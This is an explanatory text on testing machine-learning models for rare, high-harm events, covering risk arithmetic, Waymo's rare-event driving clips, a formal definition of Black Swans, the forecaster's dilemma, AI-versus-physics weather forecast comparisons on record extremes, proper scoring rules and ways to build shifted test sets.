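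Engineers often define *risk* as probability multiplied by harm. Suppose one drive in 20,000 meets an overturned vehicle, the model overlooks 30% of these vehicles, and other safety systems prevent nine out of ten of the resulting crashes. There will then be

1/20,000 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 1.5 crashes per million drives.

At an average cost of $2 million per crash, the risk from crashes is $3 per drive. If the car also scrapes a kerb on one drive in 100 and does $100 of damage each time, the risk from scrapes is $1 per drive. Crashes therefore carry three times the risk of scrapes, although they are several thousand times rarer.

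The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) proposes building this calculation into benchmarks. Each data set would divide a task into scenarios and state how severe the harm could be in each. Because nobody knows exactly how often each scenario will occur, the data set would come with a range of probability distributions over the scenarios, and a model would have to keep the risk below a chosen tolerance for all of them. One way to write the requirement is

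Σ_s q(s) · e(s) · h(s) ≤ τ for every q in Q

where q(s) is the probability of scenario s, e(s) the probability that the model's failure there causes harm, h(s) the size of the harm, τ the tolerance and Q the set of distributions considered plausible.

The driving example shows why a range is better than a single estimate. If the developers have only their 2,000 drives as evidence, the plausible rates go up to 0.15%. At that rate, the risk from overturned vehicles is $90 per drive instead of $3, a 30-fold difference that comes only from uncertainty about rarity. Overstating how rare a case is can therefore make the system look safer than it is, even though it makes the test sound more impressive.

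Money is a poor measure of some harms, so industries also use severity classes. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) describes the scheme in ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard. The scheme combines the severity of possible injuries, the chance of being in the dangerous situation (exposure), and how easily someone could still avoid the harm (controllability). It assigns each combination a required safety level from A (least strict) to D (strictest), or no level. The table shows the levels for the most severe class, life-threatening injuries that the victim may not survive.

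| Exposure | Simply controllable | Normally controllable | Difficult or impossible to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | None | None | A |
| Low | None | A | B |
| Medium | A | B | C |
| High | B | C | D |

If cars very rarely meet an overturned lorry and an attentive driver can normally brake in time, the scheme requires no special level. Without a driver, the same situation moves into the last column and requires level A. It would require level D only if it were also common. Because rarity lowers the required level, anyone who claims that a test covers serious dangers has to show that the harm would be great or the situation hard to control.

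### How much testing a safety level demands

Lohn also translates the levels into approximate failure rates per hour. The rule of three then gives the number of failure-free test hours needed to support each rate with 95% confidence.

| Level | Failures per hour | Test hours without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Least strict in aviation | 10⁻³ | 3,000 |
| Least strict for cars (A) | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
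| Strictest for cars (D) | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million |
| Strictest in aviation | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion |

A single car would have to drive continuously for about 34,000 years to complete 300 million hours. Lohn treats the rates as rough guides because some of the standards say nobody can calculate the failure probability of software this way.

Lohn's main point is that AI models fall far short of these levels even on familiar data. In 2020, the best image classifiers still made more than one error per 100 ImageNet pictures. A system that processes ten images per second handles 36,000 per hour, so it would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to reach even the least strict aviation level. This assumes that every wrong image is a failure, which is too strict for video, where the next frame can correct a mistake a tenth of a second later. He also notes that a system can be more reliable than its parts. The car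 standard, for example, allows two independent level B components to form a level D system.

A test set of rare cases can replace most of the driving. If a drive takes half an hour and one drive in 20,000 includes an overturned vehicle, the car encounters one every 10,000 hours. To keep crashes with such vehicles below 10⁻⁸ per hour, the car may crash in at most one encounter in 10,000, and 30,000 encounters without a crash would support that. It would take 300 million hours of ordinary driving to produce that many encounters, but the developers can collect or stage them instead.

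The 1,000 frames fall far short of this. If they show 24 crash scenes, even a perfect score would only support a failure rate below about 12% per scene. The calculation also assumes a base rate. If cars meet overturned vehicles 30 times as often as assumed, the model's failure rate per encounter has to be 30 times lower.

Lohn suggests grading inputs from "in distribution" to "very far OOD". Certifiers would estimate how often a system will meet inputs of each grade and set the performance required at that grade. He altered 1,000 ImageNet pictures in ten ways, such as blurring and darkening, at ten strengths each. The accuracy of five networks mostly fell gradually as the alterations got stronger, as it did with the brightened CIFAR-10 images.

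### Waymo's collection of rare driving events

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a data set of rare events published by Waymo, which operates driverless taxis. The 4,021 clips, each 20 seconds long, show events such as pedestrians behaving unexpectedly, furniture on the road and vehicles cutting across a lane. A model receives the camera images, the car's recent movements and a rough direction, and has to plan the car's path for the next five seconds.

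Xu and colleagues found the clips by applying rules to the automatic labels in Waymo's driving logs and searching the logs with a vision-language model. In a case study of 6,391,012 miles, the automatic search selected 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept around 30% of this material, which left 0.03% of the total. Waymo's page for the related competition, *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, lists a frequency of less than 0.003%, a tenth of what the case study supports.

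The 0.03% is a base rate with a known denominator, which most claims of rarity lack. But it combines all the kinds of event in the collection. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would cover about three miles with such an event, so encountering one is fairly ordinary. A particular event, such as a rider falling off a scooter in front of the car, may be far rarer, but the combined figure doesn't show how rare.

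The figure could also be too low, because it leaves out events that the search missed. Reviewing a random sample of the rejected footage would help estimate how many there were. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to check 10,000 independent clips and find no rare event before they could conclude that fewer than 0.03% of the rejected clips contain one.

As further evidence, Xu and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate the rarity of scenes from several driving data sets from 0 to 100. Waymo's scenes scored highest, with the top tenth averaging about 93. These ratings are Gemini's judgments, not measured frequencies. The instructions defined rarity partly by complexity and risk, so a dangerous but common junction could get a high rating. Xu and colleagues had also used Gemini to find the clips in one of their 11 categories, so its high ratings for those clips are partly circular.

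An event that is rare on the road may still appear in a model's training data. Waymo released 2,037 of the clips for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing. A model trained on the training clips is tested on the same categories of event, although some cities occur only in the test set.

The score is a weak measure of harm. Human raters gave three possible paths per scene between 0 and 10 points, deducting 2 for a safety violation and 1 for unnecessary braking, with further deductions at their discretion. A model's plan gets the same points as a rated path if it stays close enough to that path. It gets fewer points the further away it is, but never fewer than 4. On fast roads, "close enough" after five seconds means within 1.8 metres sideways and 7.2 metres forwards or backwards. If the best-rated path stops five metres short of an overturned lorry, a plan that hits the lorry could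 in principle get full marks.

The floor of 4 also limits how much serious failures lower the average. A model that scores 8.5 in 95% of scenes and 4 in the rest averages 8.275, which is higher than the average of a model that scores 8.2 in every scene.

Most published scores lie within a narrow range. On the hidden test set, *Poutine*, a vision-language model that won the 2025 competition, scored 7.986. The best published result by October 2026 was 8.135, reported in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026). Seo and Joa took an existing driving model that writes out its reasoning and adjusted how strongly that reasoning influences the planned path.

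Validation scores help show what the Waymo clips add to training. The table combines results from *Poutine* (2025) and *SWIFT* (2026), a paper on another driving model.

| Planned path | Trained on Waymo's clips | Validation score |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Poutine, other driving data only | No | 7.74 |
| SWIFT, before further training | No | 7.78 |
| Early version of Poutine, both kinds of data | Yes | 8.12 |
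| The path that the recorded car took | Not applicable | 8.13 |
| SWIFT, after further training | Yes | 8.27 |

Training on Waymo's clips raised the scores by 0.38 and 0.49 points. This resembles the mixed-to-test comparison used for the wheat pictures, but the models also learned about Waymo's cameras and typical driving style, so rare events may account for only part of the gain. A control model trained on the same number of ordinary Waymo clips would separate the effect of rare events from the effect of familiarity with Waymo's data.

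SWIFT scored higher than the recorded car, but the score is a weak measure of harm, so this doesn't show that SWIFT drives more safely. SWIFT also scored only 8.005 on the hidden test set. The test scenes may be harder, or SWIFT's developers may have fitted it too closely to the validation scenes.

### Black Swans in a world that doesn't change

So far, we have treated rarity and harm as facts about the world. Taleb's definition also requires surprise, which depends on what people believed. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, offer a formal definition based on the difference between the world and people's beliefs about it. They argue that a Black Swan can arise in an unchanging environment when people misjudge how likely an event is and how bad it would be. Their example is Lehman Brothers, an investment bank that went bankrupt within 72 hours. In their account,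 the bank's capacity to absorb losses stayed the same during those hours, and only investors' perception of it changed.

They model the world as a *Markov decision process*. In each state s, an agent takes an action a, receives a reward R(s, a), which is negative for harm, and moves to another state with a fixed probability. The agent perceives distorted versions of these quantities. A function u distorts rewards and a function w distorts probabilities. A pair of state and action is a Black Swan if it meets two conditions:

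1. *High risk*: R(s, a) − u(R(s, a)) < −C, so the real loss is worse than the perceived loss by more than a large constant C.
2. *Rare*: 0 < P(s, a) < ε, but w(F + P(s, a)) = w(F), where F is the total probability of all less likely pairs. The event has a small real probability, but the agent treats it as impossible.

Suppose the developers' risk assessment treats overturned vehicles as impossible and puts the loss from hitting one at 100 units. The real probability is one in 20,000 drives, and the real loss is 1,000 units. With C = 500 and ε = 1/1,000, the case meets both conditions even though the roads have not changed. The real probability is less than ε, and the difference in loss, −1,000 + 100 = −900, is less than −500.

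Lee and colleagues then prove that more experience doesn't necessarily help. As an agent gathers data, its estimates approach the world as it perceives it. Under certain conditions, the perceived value of a way of acting differs from its true value by at least a minimum amount, however much data the agent collects. This minimum rises with C and with the probability of the least likely Black Swan. For example, the developers' software might discard every frame in which a vehicle has impossible proportions, because that usually means a camera fault. It would then discard overturned lorries too, even if the developers doubled the number of drives.

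The definition covers people who ignore a small risk completely, but people don't always do that. In an example from the same paper, most people pay 15 to insure against a 1% chance of losing 1,000, although the expected loss is 10. An evaluator therefore needs to check whether a particular team ignores the risk in question, for example by looking at its hazard list and cost estimates.

To choose test cases, the developers could write down how often they expect each kind of event and what they think it would cost, then compare both figures with police and insurance records. The best candidates are events that the developers left out or considered impossible, but that appear in the records and cost far more than they assumed. This method doesn't use the model's errors, so it avoids the circularity of adversarial filtering. The developers should also look at the training objective, because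 if it penalises every wrong frame equally, overlooking an overturned lorry counts no more than mistaking a shadow for an obstacle.

### If someone can list it, is it still a Black Swan?

Overturned vehicles stop being a Black Swan for the developers once they are on a test plan, under both the formal definition and Taleb's. Jin and Lee (2025) acknowledge in *Position* that many Black Swans become merely rare events once people partly understand them. They object to relying on fixed benchmarks and want testing to continue after deployment, with controlled exposure to rare events and monitoring for new ones.

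The paper also argues that catastrophic failures are inevitable in complex AI systems. The theorem behind this claim proves only that, in any environment with at least three states and two steps, one can construct a set of misperceptions that leads to catastrophe. It doesn't prove that every real system has such misperceptions.

Listing a case in the test plan does not affect the model, because the model does not learn from the plan. A fixed test can still measure how the model handles a gray swan, which is useful because such events do happen.

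A good score on listed cases is still weak evidence of how a model will do on unlisted ones. Suppose the model handles 30 listed kinds of rare event without a failure. If those 30 were a random sample of all kinds, the rule of three would show with 95% confidence that the model fails on fewer than 10% of them. But people can't sample kinds of event they haven't thought of, and the kinds they do think of may also be easier for the model.

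Later events can partly fill this gap. The developers could freeze the model and their list of hazards, wait a year, and collect every serious incident on their roads that the list had missed. If they take the incidents from police and insurance records, the selection won't depend on their imagination or the model's errors. The same records would show how often each kind of incident happened and how much damage it did. The set would probably be small, and it would leave out surprises that did no damage that year.

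## Does scoring only the extreme events distort the result?

Suppose the driving model's developers collect a year of serious incidents and replay the footage from the seconds before each one. A crash follows in every clip, so a model that always predicts a crash gets a perfect score. The set contains no uneventful drives, so the score doesn't reflect how often that model would brake unnecessarily.

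*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gave this problem its name. A test set chosen for its extreme outcomes penalizes *misses* (events that happened but that the model didn't predict) but not *false alarms* (predicted events that didn't happen). Always predicting disaster then becomes a good strategy, and a careful forecaster looks incompetent. The paper's examples include economists whom newspapers celebrated for predicting the 2007–08 financial crisis, though correctly predicting one crash is little evidence of skill if the same person predicts one every year.

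### Why a good forecast looks bad on extreme days

Suppose a summer day in some town reaches 40° with probability 0.1 and 30° otherwise, and nobody can tell in advance which days will be hot. If the penalty is the squared error (the square of the difference between forecast and outcome), the best single number to forecast is the average, 31°. Its squared error is 81 on hot days and 1 on the others:

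0.1 × 81 + 0.9 × 1 = 9

A constant forecast of 40° has a squared error of 0 on hot days and 100 on the others, which averages 90. It is ten times worse overall, but looks perfect if only the hot days are scored.

The same thing happens when forecasters know something about each case. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part with variance 1/3 and random noise with variance 2/3. The perfect forecast is the predictable part, and the "extremist" forecast always adds 2.5 to it. Over all outcomes, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the perfect forecast and 6.96 for the extremist one. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist forecast did better, with an error of 1.61 compared with 2.12 for the perfect forecast.

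This happens because noise usually accounts for part of an extreme outcome's size. When the outcome in this simulation is 2, the perfect forecast averages only 0.67, because only a third of the variance is predictable. The extremist forecast averages 3.17, which is slightly closer to 2. Selecting cases by the forecast avoids the problem, because when the perfect forecast is 2, the outcomes also average 2.

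The distortion depends on how predictable the outcomes are. When Lerch and colleagues reduced the noise enough, the perfect forecast also scored best on the extreme cases.

Restricting a test to extremes can produce absurd results with real data too. One study compared four models of US inflation from 1985 to 2011. Over all quarters, each model forecast the current quarter better than the quarter a year ahead, as one would expect. On the roughly 10% of quarters with the highest inflation, all four seemed to forecast better a year ahead.

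### The dispute over record-breaking weather

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, April 2026) compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the European Centre's single high-resolution physics-based forecast. A case counted as a record if the temperature or wind speed at a grid point went beyond every ERA5 value for that place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Neighbouring grid points often broke records in the same heatwave, so there were far fewer independent events.

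Most of the AI models had smaller errors than HRES over all cases, but on record-breaking events alone, HRES did better at almost every *lead time* (how far ahead the forecast is for), with the largest advantage at short ones. The AI models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft upper limit. Sebastian Engelke, one of the study's authors, said in a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) that for the most extreme events "physics-based models remain indispensable".

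Zhang and colleagues ran two checks for the forecaster's dilemma. In the first, they shifted each model's forecasts up and down and counted both misses and false alarms. For any share of records caught, HRES raised fewer false alarms than the AI models. This is substantial evidence for HRES, since the dilemma can't explain this result.

The second check selected cases by the forecasts, keeping those where both HRES and a version of GraphCast predicted a record. HRES again did better. But this selection leaves out the false alarms that HRES raised alone, which the original test had also ignored.

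In June 2026, Biegert, Allen and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion using forecasts for the same year, in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*. For each grid point and lead time, they used the test data to work out what weather tended to follow a forecast of each size, and so turned every forecast into a probability distribution. They then scored all cases, with the emphasis on extremes. GraphCast and FuXi ranked as the most informative models in most settings, including at thresholds that corresponded to records.

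This method measures how much useful information a forecast contains after its systematic errors are corrected, not how good the forecast is as issued. The study also used a coarser grid than Zhang and colleagues, so the scoring method may not explain all of the disagreement.

### Comparing probabilities instead of single numbers

In October 2026, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues argued in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that the comparison with HRES was unfair. An AI model trained to minimize squared error learns to forecast the average of the possible outcomes, like the 31° in the example. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, so it can forecast 40°.

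This explains why the AI models predict too few records, but it doesn't fully explain why HRES had smaller errors on them. Suppose the temperature reaches 40° on a tenth of days and 30° on the rest, and a model forecasts 40° on a tenth of days chosen at random and 30° on the others. It predicts the right number of hot days, but its average squared error on them is 90, worse than the 81 it would get by always forecasting 31°. To do better than that constant forecast on hot days, a single simulation must either forecast heat on the right days more often than chance or forecast heat too often.

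Wessel and colleagues avoided the difficulty by comparing *ensembles*, sets of forecasts that together give a probability for each outcome. They tested GenCast and FGN, two of the models from the study of 178 cyclones, against the physics-based IFS-ENS on land temperatures from 2022. They set the thresholds in advance from the 1979–2017 data and scored every case, whether or not it broke a record.

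One of their measures was the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability of the event and o is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. In the example, an honest forecast of a 10% chance of 40° scores

0.1 × (0.1 − 1)² + 0.9 × (0.1 − 0)² = 0.09

on average. A forecaster who always gives a probability of 0 scores 0.10, and one who always gives a probability of 1 scores 0.90. Lower is better, so honesty wins. Scores that reward honest probabilities in this way are called *proper*.

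Three days ahead, FGN's Brier score for heat records was 24% better than that of IFS-ENS, and GenCast's was 21% better. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the IFS-ENS ensemble, compared with 9–17% for FGN and 11–21% for GenCast. Part of the difference came from systematic errors. After a simple statistical adjustment to correct them, IFS-ENS missed about as few records as the AI models, although its Brier score improved by only 14%.

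The result depends on which data count as the truth. ERA5 contained 622,799 record cases in 2022, and the European Centre's operational analysis contained 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. The figures for FGN and GenCast use the operational analysis, and their developers had fine-tuned both models on it. With ERA5 as the truth, IFS-ENS did better on records three days ahead. Wessel and colleagues also compared the forecasts with measurements from 5,778 weather stations. Against these measurements, FGN's Brier score for records three days ahead was 10% better than that of IFS-ENS, and GenCast's was 7% better.

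These results cover one variable in one year and aren't evidence about cold or wind records. They also don't directly contradict the earlier finding about HRES, because the two studies tested different AI models and different kinds of forecast.

### The same forecasts under different scores

Also in October, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, tested how far the choice of score determines the winner. Zhang had led the study that favoured HRES.

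They compared HRES with Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora, another AI model, on forecasts 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 days ahead from 708 start times in 2022. They again defined records for each grid point and month against 1979–2017, and used the same observations for all four models. The table shows their results for heat records. The miss rate is the share of actual records that a model didn't predict, and the false alarm ratio is the share of its predicted records that didn't happen. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

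| Model | Miss rate | False alarm ratio | Correct predictions per 100 actual records | False alarms per 100 actual records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 46.9% | 65.1% | 53 | 99 |
| Pangu-Weather | 81.6% | 49.8% | 18 | 18 |
| GraphCast | 69.9% | 49.8% | 30 | 30 |
| Aurora | 73.2% | 29.4% | 27 | 11 |

HRES caught nearly twice as many heat records as Aurora but raised about nine times as many false alarms. Which is better depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm.

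The *outcome-weighted* mean squared error ignores false alarms completely. For forecasts x₁, …, x_n, outcomes y₁, …, y_n and thresholds t₁, …, t_n, it is

owMSE = Σᵢ rᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ)² / Σᵢ rᵢ

where rᵢ is 1 if yᵢ > tᵢ and 0 otherwise. In words, it is the average squared error on the cases where the extreme event happened. The forecast that minimizes it is E[Y | Y > t], the average outcome *given that* the event happens, even if the event is very unlikely. In the example with a threshold of 35°, that forecast is 40° every day.

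The *threshold-weighted* mean squared error includes every case but counts only the errors that involve values above the threshold:

| Case | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Hit (x > t, y > t) | (x − y)² |
| Miss (x ≤ t, y > t) | (y − t)² |
| False alarm (x > t, y ≤ t) | (x − t)² + 2(x − t)(t − y) |
| Neither (x ≤ t, y ≤ t) | 0 |

Its average over all cases is the twMSE. (For cold records, the inequalities and differences are reversed.)

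The twMSE has a bias in the opposite direction. With a threshold of 35°, forecasting 30° on a day that reaches 40° gives a penalty of 5² = 25. Forecasting 40° on a day that reaches 30° gives a penalty of 5² + 2 × 5 × 5 = 75. The twMSE therefore penalizes the false alarm three times as much as the miss, although both forecasts are wrong by 10°. Biegert and colleagues warn against reading this as a ratio of real economic costs.

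The next table applies the scores to the town with one hot day in ten.

| Forecast | Squared error on hot days (owMSE) | Squared error on all days | twMSE, threshold 35° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31° every day | 81 | 9 | 2.5 |
| 40° every day | 0 | 90 | 67.5 |
| 40° on a random tenth of days, 30° on the rest | 90 | 18 | 9 |
| 20° every day | 400 | 130 | 2.5 |

The last row shows another weakness. The twMSE treats all forecasts below the threshold alike, so an absurdly low forecast of 20° does as well as the best possible single number. To minimize the twMSE, a forecaster should also stay at or below 35° unless the average of the possible outcomes is higher, which in this town requires a chance of more than 50% that the day will reach 40°. A hospital preparing for heatstroke patients would want to know about a much smaller chance.

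HRES generally had the lowest outcome-weighted error for heat, cold and wind records at all lead times. Its threshold-weighted error was much higher than that of all three AI models at the longer lead times, and Aurora's was generally the lowest. False alarms accounted for 86% of HRES's threshold-weighted error on heat records but only 19% of Aurora's, which came mostly from misses.

Biegert and colleagues also measured separately how informative and how well calibrated the forecasts were. The models were similarly informative, except for Pangu-Weather, which was less so, and most of the difference in scores came from calibration. They conclude that HRES leads on records only under the outcome-weighted error. This is fair for these forecasts, but the lead may not come entirely from predicting too many records. HRES predicted 52% more heat records than occurred, but about the right number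 of wind records and slightly too few cold records. One day ahead, it also had marginally the smallest squared error over all cases, so its forecasts may have been more informative at short range.

Every model was scored against the same observations, but these came from the analysis used to start HRES's own forecasts, so the comparison may slightly favour HRES. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if the individual scores were independent, and errors at neighbouring grid points are likely to be related.

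### Scores that reward honest probabilities

Multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the true probability density of the outcome is g(y) and the weight is w(y). As Lerch and colleagues explain, the forecaster then gets the best expected score by reporting

f(y) = w(y)g(y) / ∫ w(z)g(z) dz

instead of g. If w is 1 above 35° and 0 below it, the forecaster in the example should claim to be certain of 40°, just as if the evaluators had thrown out the ordinary days.

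The weight has to apply to the thresholds in the score and not to the outcomes. The *threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score* does this:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫_t^∞ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if it was and 0 otherwise. The formula adds up the Brier scores for all thresholds above t, so it measures whether a forecast gives good probabilities both for the event and for its size. In the simulation, the perfect forecast again scored better than the extremist one on this measure.

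Even a proper score needs enough extreme events in the test data. If no outcome exceeds the threshold, the forecast that gives the least probability to values above it gets the best twCRPS. Lerch and colleagues drew samples of 100 outcomes from a distribution with frequent extremes and found that, at very high thresholds, tests based on weighted scores increasingly favoured a forecast that made extremes too unlikely. In a Black Swan test, a short record with few or no extreme events can therefore make an overconfident model look best.

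### How to choose the cases

Testers can safely select cases by their inputs, or by circumstances knowable before the outcome. For example, a tester of heat forecasts could score every day that began with dry soil and high pressure over the region, whether it stayed mild or broke a record. Selecting by the forecast is also safe, for instance by scoring every day on which a model gave at least a 20% chance of a record. That sample reveals false alarms, but finding misses requires a second sample of days with lower probabilities.

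Sometimes an event is so rare that testers can find examples only by starting from the outcome. Suppose they want to know whether a model can predict that a pedestrian will step into the road, and they have 500 clips in which one did. They should add clips of pedestrians who stood at similar kerbs, on similar streets and at similar times of day, but didn't step into the road. These *matched ordinary cases* show whether the model predicts danger whenever it detects a pedestrian.

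The developers also need a suitable score. If they add 500 ordinary clips, half of the pedestrians in the test step out, compared with perhaps one in 200 on real streets. A model that gives honest probabilities for real streets would look far too relaxed. Counting each ordinary clip 199 times restores the true proportion, and the Brier score then rewards honest probabilities again. If the developers care more about misses than about false alarms, they can state the cost of each and compare the total costs. (The cyclone retraining experiment also chose its storms by their outcome, but the test on weaker storms would have exposed a model that exaggerated everything.)

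The forecaster's dilemma doesn't arise when the input determines the answer. If a frame clearly shows an overturned lorry across the lane, "blocked" is certainly correct, and a perfect model would get every such frame right however the developers chose the frames. The 1,000 sideways frames therefore don't put a good model at a disadvantage. But a model that answers "blocked" to everything would also get them all right, so the developers also need to report the model's false alarms on ordinary frames.

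The dilemma can return when annotators disagree about a label. Suppose a lorry lies half on the hard shoulder, and only 30% of annotators would say that it blocks the lane. If one annotator labels each frame and the developers keep only the frames labelled "blocked", the most accurate answer, "clear", will count as wrong in every frame they keep. Choosing frames by the lorry's position, before anyone labels them, would avoid this.

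## How can shifted test data be made and kept apart from validation data?

Developers who choose test cases by their inputs can get those inputs by splitting data they already have, collecting new data, altering or simulating images, or calculating extreme events with a model. The cases must be far from the training data but still belong to the task. For example, a model that learned to complete Python code and fails on Java has failed at its task only if the developers meant it to complete code in general.

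### Splitting data by time, place or structure

To split data this way, developers need to know which *domain* each example came from, such as a hospital, a country or a year. Koh and colleagues describe the training and test distributions as two mixtures of domains:

P_train = Σ_d q_d^train P_d

P_test = Σ_d q_d^test P_d

P_d is the distribution of data within domain d, and q_d is that domain's share of the mixture. In *domain generalization*, q_d is zero in training for every test domain. In *subpopulation shift*, the training data include every test domain, but in different proportions.

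FMoW, the collection of satellite images in WILDS, combines a split by time with a comparison between regions. Models train on images from before 2013 and have to identify land use in images from 2016 or later, in regions that also occur in training. Differences in accuracy between regions appeared only when the test images came from later years, so a tester who split the data by region alone would have missed them.

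Chemists can split molecules by structure. OGB-MolPCBA contains about 438,000 molecules, grouped by their shared molecular skeleton, or *scaffold*. Models predict the results of 128 laboratory tests. Their average precision was 34.4% with a random split and 27.2% when the test molecules had scaffolds missing from training.

Splitting existing data takes little work and uses real examples, but a large data set may contain few domains. Camelyon17 has 455,954 image patches from only five hospitals, so a test on one of them is weak evidence about hospitals in general. A split can also leave near copies in the training data, as it did with the cubic crystals, or separate clean data from noisy data. Koh and colleagues suspect that noise affected their tests on records of New York police stops, where models predicted whether a person carried a weapon. Accuracy differed greatly between places and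 racial groups, but training models specifically on the groups with the lowest accuracy did not reduce the differences. They think the records for those groups were noisier, possibly because of biased policing.

### Photographing new cases

Collecting new data gives testers more control. For ObjectNet, a test set from 2019, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues paid people to photograph objects in their homes and told each person which object to use, how to turn it, where to put it and what angle to photograph it from. They collected 50,000 images in 313 categories, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet's. On the overlapping categories, leading image classifiers were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate than on ImageNet.

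Because the instructions named the object, the labels are more reliable than those of pictures found through web searches. But homes also differ from the settings of ImageNet's photographs in clutter and lighting, so we can't attribute the whole drop to unusual angles and backgrounds. Household objects are a narrow sample of what a model might have to recognise.

New collections can contain marks that reveal their source. ObjectNet's images have a deliberate one, a red border one pixel wide that helps to detect whether somebody has trained on them. Testers have to remove it before running a model. The driving model's developers could create such a mark by accident if they laid scrap lorries on their sides at a test track. Every frame of an overturned lorry would then show the same tarmac and fence, so the developers would again need upright lorries for comparison.

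### Altering and simulating images

It is easier to start from an existing test set and damage the images. Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C in 2019 by applying 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and compression, to ImageNet's validation images at five strengths each. They compared each network's errors with those of AlexNet, an older network. For corruption c, the score is

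CE_c = Σ_s E_s,c(network) / Σ_s E_s,c(AlexNet)

where E_s,c is the error rate at strength s. The average over all 15 corruptions was 76.7% for ResNet-50. On clean images, ResNet-50 made only about 55% as many errors as AlexNet, so corruption removed much of its advantage.

Artificial changes to test data usually leave the labels correct, and the tester knows exactly what changed. But these changes may not resemble the shifts that occur when the model is used. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work in which models were robust to image corruption but not to the change from one real data set to another. They also cite a case in which training on artificially blurred images improved accuracy on photographs with real blur.

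Altered copies of test examples can also leak into training. The usual version of Rotated MNIST, a set of handwritten digits turned by different angles, uses the same 1,000 digits at every angle. A model tested on one angle has therefore trained on the same digits at other angles. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz considered this a leak and gave each angle its own digits.

Developers can use a three-dimensional model of a lorry to render views that they could never photograph safely. In *Strike (with) a Pose* (2019), Alcorn and colleagues rendered familiar objects, including vehicles, in random positions. An image classifier that easily recognised the objects in their usual positions misclassified them in 97% of possible positions. But many random positions, such as a bus hanging nose down in the air, never occur on a road. For a driving test, developers should render only positions in which a vehicle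 could come to rest, and include upright vehicles in the same scenes for comparison.

### Making a hurricane turn west

None of these methods can easily produce a storm stronger than any in the record. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) generates such storms by changing the conditions from which a real one developed.

They worked mainly with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in September 2022 and reached Nova Scotia. Hurricane Sandy's sharp westward turn into the US East Coast in 2012 is unique in the record. They wanted to know how the weather on 22 September 2022 would have had to differ for Fiona to make the same turn two days later.

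They used NeuralGCM, a weather model that solves physical equations for the large-scale flow and corrects the result with a neural network. The model is *differentiable*, which means a computer can calculate how a small change in each starting value would affect the forecast. The procedure repeats four steps 1,000 times.

1. Run a two-day forecast from the current starting conditions, which are those of ERA5 in the first round.
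2. Calculate a loss, a number that falls as the forecast gets closer to the target.
3. Calculate how the loss depends on each starting value.
4. Change the starting values slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

This is *gradient descent*, the method that trains most neural networks, applied to the weather instead of the network. In simplified notation, the loss is

J = (h − g)² + (α_i/N) Σ (T − T_ERA5)² + (α_t/N) Σ (Z₁ − Z₀)²

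Here h is the forecast height of the 1,000 hPa pressure surface near where Sandy came ashore. A low height means low pressure, and the target g is 1,000 metres below sea level. The second term penalises starting temperatures T that differ from those in ERA5. The third penalises large changes in the height field Z during the first hour, which would indicate unphysical noise in the starting conditions. N is the number of values in each sum, and α_i and α_t weight the penalties.

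NeuralGCM forecast a storm near Nova Scotia with a central pressure of 976 hPa when it started from the unaltered conditions. When it started from the altered ones, the storm turned sharply west and reached 919 hPa at the target, compared with 940 hPa for Sandy. Most of the effect came from changes to the weather around the hurricane, especially to a trough in the jet stream that merged with it. The same procedure turned four other hurricanes into Sandy-like storms of 922 to 936 hPa.

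These pressures depend on how much change the user allows. When Hakim and Agrawal multiplied α_i by five, the altered Fiona reached only 940 hPa, and it reached 896 hPa with no penalty. They call the choice of α_i arbitrary, so 919 hPa is not an estimate of how strong such a storm could get.

### Sampling very rare heat waves

Gradient descent produces an example of an extreme event but doesn't show how often such events occur. *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather* (Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that also estimates the frequency. The paper applies it to heat waves in France and the US Midwest, defined by a region's average temperature over a week.

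The algorithm started with 400 summer simulations in PlaSim, a relatively simple physics-based climate model. At set times, an *AI emulator*, a fast neural network trained on 100 years of PlaSim's output, forecast how hot each simulated summer would become. The algorithm copied the simulations that were forecast to have a heat wave, ended many of the others, and continued running the remaining simulations and the copies in PlaSim. The copies then diverged, and some became hotter still.

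Copying makes heat waves far too common among the simulations, so the algorithm corrects for it with weights. In the simplest case, if it makes four copies of a simulation, each copy counts for a quarter of the original in the final probability.

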